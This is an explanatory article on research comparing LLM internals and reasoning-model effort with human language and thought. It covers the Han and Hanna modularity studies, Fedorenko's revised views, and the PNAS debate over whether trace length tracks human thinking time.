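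The language row closely but imperfectly resembles the human evidence. Losing the language neurons barely affected reasoning, even though many of the reasoning problems were in words. People with global aphasia, however, cannot solve a problem they have to read. The minimal pairs probably explain this difference. Comparing the two sentences in a pair picks out neurons that help the model choose between "is" and "are", but cancels out most of what it needs to read either sentence. So Han and colleagues found neurons specialised for choices about grammar and word meaning, which may be only part of what a model uses to understand language.

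### Could the subject matter explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain also use similar wording. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. To test whether this similarity could produce the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both halves correctly for 77 percent of the language pairs, but for only 3 to 9 percent of the pairs in each of the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would get 25 percent, and GPT-2 scored lower because it tended to give both halves the same answer.

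GPT-2 had a division between language and everything else but no clear division among the kinds of reasoning. It does represent the meanings of words about objects and people, so Han and colleagues conclude that vocabulary alone does not create the finer divisions. This is decent evidence, but GPT-2 is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the difference could be due to its size or its ability.

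They also controlled statistically for similarity between the prompts. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more, but the effect was much weaker when they controlled for sentence meaning (0.14) than for shared vocabulary (0.38). Some of the apparent modularity may therefore reflect similar prompts. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format.

The match with the brain is also partly assumed. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, and that they assigned those tasks to domains based on what is generally known about each brain network. They assign syllogisms, along with arithmetic and code, to the multiple demand network, although Kean and colleagues found that syllogisms activate different areas.

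### Why the two studies disagree

Model size may explain some of the difference, since separation could increase as models grow. The two teams also examined different components. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Han and colleagues looked at neurons inside those blocks. Two tasks could use different neurons in the same block, and a map of the connections between blocks would not show this. Hanna and colleagues did repeat their analysis on what they call neurons, but these were the outputs of components, not the neurons inside them.

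The number of components each team counted probably matters just as much. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1 percent of neurons, where overlap was about four times higher within domains than across them. With the top 5 percent, overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them, a ratio of only 1.4. Hanna and colleagues' medians of 0.15 and 0.11 give almost the same ratio. Larger sets overlap more even if chosen at random, and neurons are not directly comparable with the connections Hanna and colleagues counted. Still, both results are consistent with a model that has a few highly specialised components and many shared ones.

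Han and colleagues also suggest that the earlier study grouped several kinds of thinking into a single "functional" class. If arithmetic and social reasoning use different parts of a model, functional tasks should not overlap much with one another. That is a fair point, but it cannot explain why the formal tasks overlapped so little. The choice of tasks might explain this. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are versions of the same test, matching "this" or "these" to a noun, and near-duplicates naturally share neurons. The highest overlap in Hanna and colleagues' study, 0.43, was also between two similar tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

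### Does separation improve a model?

These results support part of the 2024 proposal, because some separation between language and reasoning arises in ordinary LLMs although nobody designed it in. Han and colleagues suggest that the separation prevents interference. Predicting the last pages of a detective novel may require logic, a sense of people's motives and some physics at once. If these computations shared neurons, they could disrupt one another, and training on one skill could overwrite another. If this is right, separation should improve a model's performance, but Han and colleagues left testing that to future work.

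The evidence for a link between separation and ability is weak. GPT-2 lacks both the finer divisions and the ability to reason, but ability could produce separation, or size could produce both. Among the six larger models, ability does not clearly rise with separation. OLMo-2-32B had the highest ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap, 5.9, yet it met the accuracy threshold on only 35 of the 46 tasks. Qwen2.5-72B met it on all 46 with a ratio of 4.1. Six models are too few to settle the matter, and each model's ratio covers only the tasks it passed. Hanna and colleagues add that if models that struggle with reasoning already separate it from grammar, separation may not be enough to make them good at it.

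A direct test would train two models on the same data with the same computing power, push only one of them to specialise, and compare them on unfamiliar problems. The closest work that Han and colleagues cite is *Mixture of cognitive reasoners* (2026), in which Badr AlKhamissi and others gave a model's experts brain-like specialities. They report that the model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. Those gains are useful, but they don't show that specialisation improves reasoning.

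## How did her view change when models learned to reason?

Between 2023 and 2026, Fedorenko changed her mind about how soon neural networks would be able to reason, but she still held that people do not think in language.

### From "fail" to "spotty"

In the abstract of the January 2023 preprint, Mahowald and colleagues wrote that LLMs were "close to mastering formal competence" but "still fail at functional competence tasks". In the 2024 version, they wrote that performance on functional tasks "remains spotty and often requires specialized fine-tuning and/or coupling with external ...". They removed a line that called LLMs "good models of language but incomplete models of human thought". They ended the new abstract by suggesting that, to use language as humans do, a model would need both competences, and perhaps separate mechanisms for them.

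The body of the preprint was already more cautious than its abstract. Mahowald and colleagues used "LLM" mainly for "pure" language models such as the original GPT-3, which learn only by predicting text. They regarded ChatGPT as more than an LLM because OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback. They also said they were not suggesting that systems built on LLMs would "necessarily run up against hard limits". A model with extra training in reasoning is one of those systems, so its success does not contradict their claims about text prediction. Readers could easily have missed this, since one section is headed "LLMs are great at pretending to think".

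### Fedorenko's forecast

Fedorenko herself had been more pessimistic. In November 2025, MIT News' *The cost of thinking* quoted her as saying that "up until recently" she was among those who thought neural networks were good at perception and language, but that networks able to reason were "a long ways off". Then large reasoning models appeared, and she said they "seem to do much better at a lot of these thinking tasks", such as solving mathematical problems and writing code. She changed her forecast because of what the models could do, and did not cite any new finding about the brain or the models' internal workings.

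A reasoning model is an LLM that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and the training program rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, making the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Andrea de Varda, a postdoctoral researcher in Fedorenko's laboratory, told MIT News that models had needed "more space to perform the actual computations". OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024, after the paper by Mahowald and colleagues came out.

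Fedorenko still does not credit every LLM with reasoning. In the Click Here podcast episode *Reverse engineering us* (2026), she says of early models and "even a lot of current LLMs" that they "clearly don't reason like humans". She describes large reasoning models as a separate class because they are trained on mathematical and other reasoning problems as well as language. The episode came out in April, but the presenter had visited her laboratory the previous autumn, so it reflects the same stage of her thinking as the MIT News interview.

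### Human time and model tokens

A model could get the right answers even if the problems that were hard for it differed from those that were hard for people. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in *PNAS*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), with Fedorenko as senior author, tested whether the same problems are hard for both. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems and timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the reasoning trace instead of measuring time, because running time depends heavily on the hardware.

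The abstract of an early preprint mentions four reasoning domains, but the published study used seven tasks:

- arithmetic in digits
- arithmetic in words
- syllogisms
- judging whether statements are consistent
- working out one relation from others, as when A is taller than B and B is taller than C
- judging causes in short scenarios
- the ARC puzzles, in which a person sees how pairs of coloured grids differ, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid

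The main model was DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the team repeated the comparison with five other models whose weights are public.

Within each task, they asked whether the problems that took people longest also took models the most tokens. Across tasks, they compared the averages, for instance whether ARC puzzles took people more time and models more tokens than syllogisms did. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), which later reused six of the tasks, reports that the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them. The 0.57 means that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. The 0.97 is less secure than it looks because it rests on only seven points. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

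Fedorenko called the convergence "really quite striking", since the companies that build these models do not care whether the models work the way people do. De Varda demonstrated the effect for Click Here. A model wrote 264 tokens to subtract 4 from 25, and far more for a problem that combined division, addition and multiplication. The number of tokens rose with difficulty, but 264 is a lot for a subtraction that most adults do at once.

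### The exchange in *PNAS*

Three critical letters followed in the same journal. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the tokens contribute to the model's answers. They varied how much reasoning OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. On a set of 12 sums, the model also wrote about as many tokens for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, although people took longer over the double-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suspect that training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, so a model learns how long an answer should be.

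De Varda and his co-authors replied in *Reasoning traces are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of problem complexity*. They argued that trace length does increase with the features that make sums hard for people, and that the trace for "2 + 2" is long only because a model writes at least that much for any problem.

The accuracy result is hard to interpret. Reasoning models get nearly all the arithmetic right, so more reasoning cannot help them much, just as extra time would not make most people better at 3 + 4. But if a model does about as well without a reasoning trace, the number of tokens it normally writes is a doubtful measure of how much work it needs to do.

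In a second letter, Y. Hu suggested that the written steps might steer the model towards an answer without describing how it gets there. The reply was that traces need not be faithful to measure how much computation a problem takes, and that people's spoken accounts of their own thinking are not a transparent record of it either. This is a good but incomplete answer. The study counted tokens and did not rely on their content, but the length of a trace must still depend on the underlying computation, which Vankov and colleagues dispute.

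In the third letter, Dujmović argued that similar effort does not show similar mechanisms. He compared a bird and a car, which might, for example, both take longer over a longer journey without moving in the same way. De Varda and his co-authors defended the match as an empirical regularity that needs explaining. In their view, it shows that people and models distribute effort similarly, a modest claim that the data support. They did not take it to show that people and models follow the same procedure, and they accepted that more evidence is needed.

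### Later tests of the match

Hu and Wang tested gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model, and hardly changed with the setting. Hu and Wang conclude that models learn during training how to divide effort between problems. The evidence for this is weak, because the setting had little effect on the length of the traces, especially in arithmetic, so the correlations would not be expected to change much.

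Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more useful. They compared addition against subtraction, sums without carrying against sums with it, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. The models used more tokens on the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's traces had the same pattern. The 48 comparisons are not independent, because they repeat the same problems at three nearly identical settings, but they still make the 12 sums in the letter from Vankov and colleagues look like too small a sample.

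Hu and Wang also cite an experiment that counts against the idea that models only copy the length of worked solutions. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's traces. These imitators also learn to write long traces, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copying were enough to produce the match, the imitators should have matched human times more closely.

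Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems that require abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The 120 participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance (the phone is correct). A model might have learned that some types of syllogism usually need long answers, but the wording of these problems does not show which ones are hard.

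Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur controlled for length. The correlations for seven reasoning models were between 0.23 and 0.55. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning but was told to think step by step. It was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, which was not significantly higher. With 160 items, the study could have missed a real difference of that size, so it leaves open how much of the correlation comes from training in reasoning. The models and the people also tended to fail on the same items. People chose correctly 82.5 percent of the time on items that R1 got right and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong.

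People and models differ most clearly when they fail. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the *PNAS* data and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On ARC, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while the models' traces were longer when they failed. Some people seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed ARC traces contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang controlled for length.

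The causal scenarios showed the same pattern, although the human difference there was not statistically significant. On the relational problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but not when he combined the data. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the analysis compares different models on a problem, not repeated attempts by one model. Still, the ARC result is a good reason not to read too much into the original correlations, because two systems can find the same problems hard but respond to the difficulty differently.

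### Thinking without language

A month after MIT News published her revised forecast, Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that the brain's language network is "very similar in many ways to early LLMs". She meant models that had learned how words relate to one another, not models trained to reason. She called the network "pretty shallow". It handles chunks of up to about ten words, and it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence that makes sense.

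In *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, a November 2026 interview in Nautilus, she said there is "strong evidence" that people do not think in language. She added that inner speech cannot be essential to complex thought, since a fair number of people report having none. She said the best current guess, which she credits to the field, is that much of human thought resembles pieces of computer code. Researchers call this the "probabilistic language of thought", a name she thinks has added to the confusion because nobody speaks the "language" in it.

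De Varda doubts that reasoning models think in words, although they appear to and so look like a counterexample. He told MIT News that their traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the real computation probably takes place in "an abstract, non-linguistic representation space", much as people think without language.

Several experiments support the first half of this argument. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from the lab of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, in which a model did as well on a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant traces as with correct ones. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. In another study, between 30 and 60 percent of the steps that public models wrote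 had little effect on their answers to mathematical questions.

Kambhampati draws a different conclusion from such results. He thinks that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the tokens help the way mumbling to oneself can jog the memory. Both explanations predict that a model will sometimes write nonsense and then answer correctly, so faulty traces are not evidence for one over the other. Evidence from inside the models is more relevant. Han and colleagues found that LLMs use partly separate neurons for grammar and for reasoning, which fits de Varda's suggestion but does not show what form the reasoning takes.

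Fedorenko's comments about code are compatible with her group's own study if a network can learn to process symbols without being designed to. The two might seem to conflict because code consists of symbols and rules, while de Varda and colleagues presented their results as a challenge to the view that humanlike thinking needs an architecture with symbols built in. Vankov and colleagues note that researchers are still debating whether reasoning models learn to process symbols in this way.

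### Model reasoning in late 2026

When Mahowald and colleagues listed the failures of LLMs in 2024, they included arithmetic with large numbers. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models have also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao have used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems from several branches of mathematics.

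Evidence that models fail at a task can go out of date quickly. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on some surprisingly simple problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that this came from a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. The researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that results from smaller public models may not hold for the best private ones. This also applies to the work on thinking time, because the *PNAS* study and its follow-ups all used public models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not release the raw traces of their reasoning models.

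The most impressive results are in mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer and developers can therefore reward it. Fedorenko also gave these examples when explaining why she changed her mind. She and de Varda still wanted to know whether reasoning models could handle problems that depend on unwritten knowledge of the world. Guiomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, found that reasoning made models more like people in how they draw conclusions from evidence, but a persistent gap remained between models and people in how they gather it.
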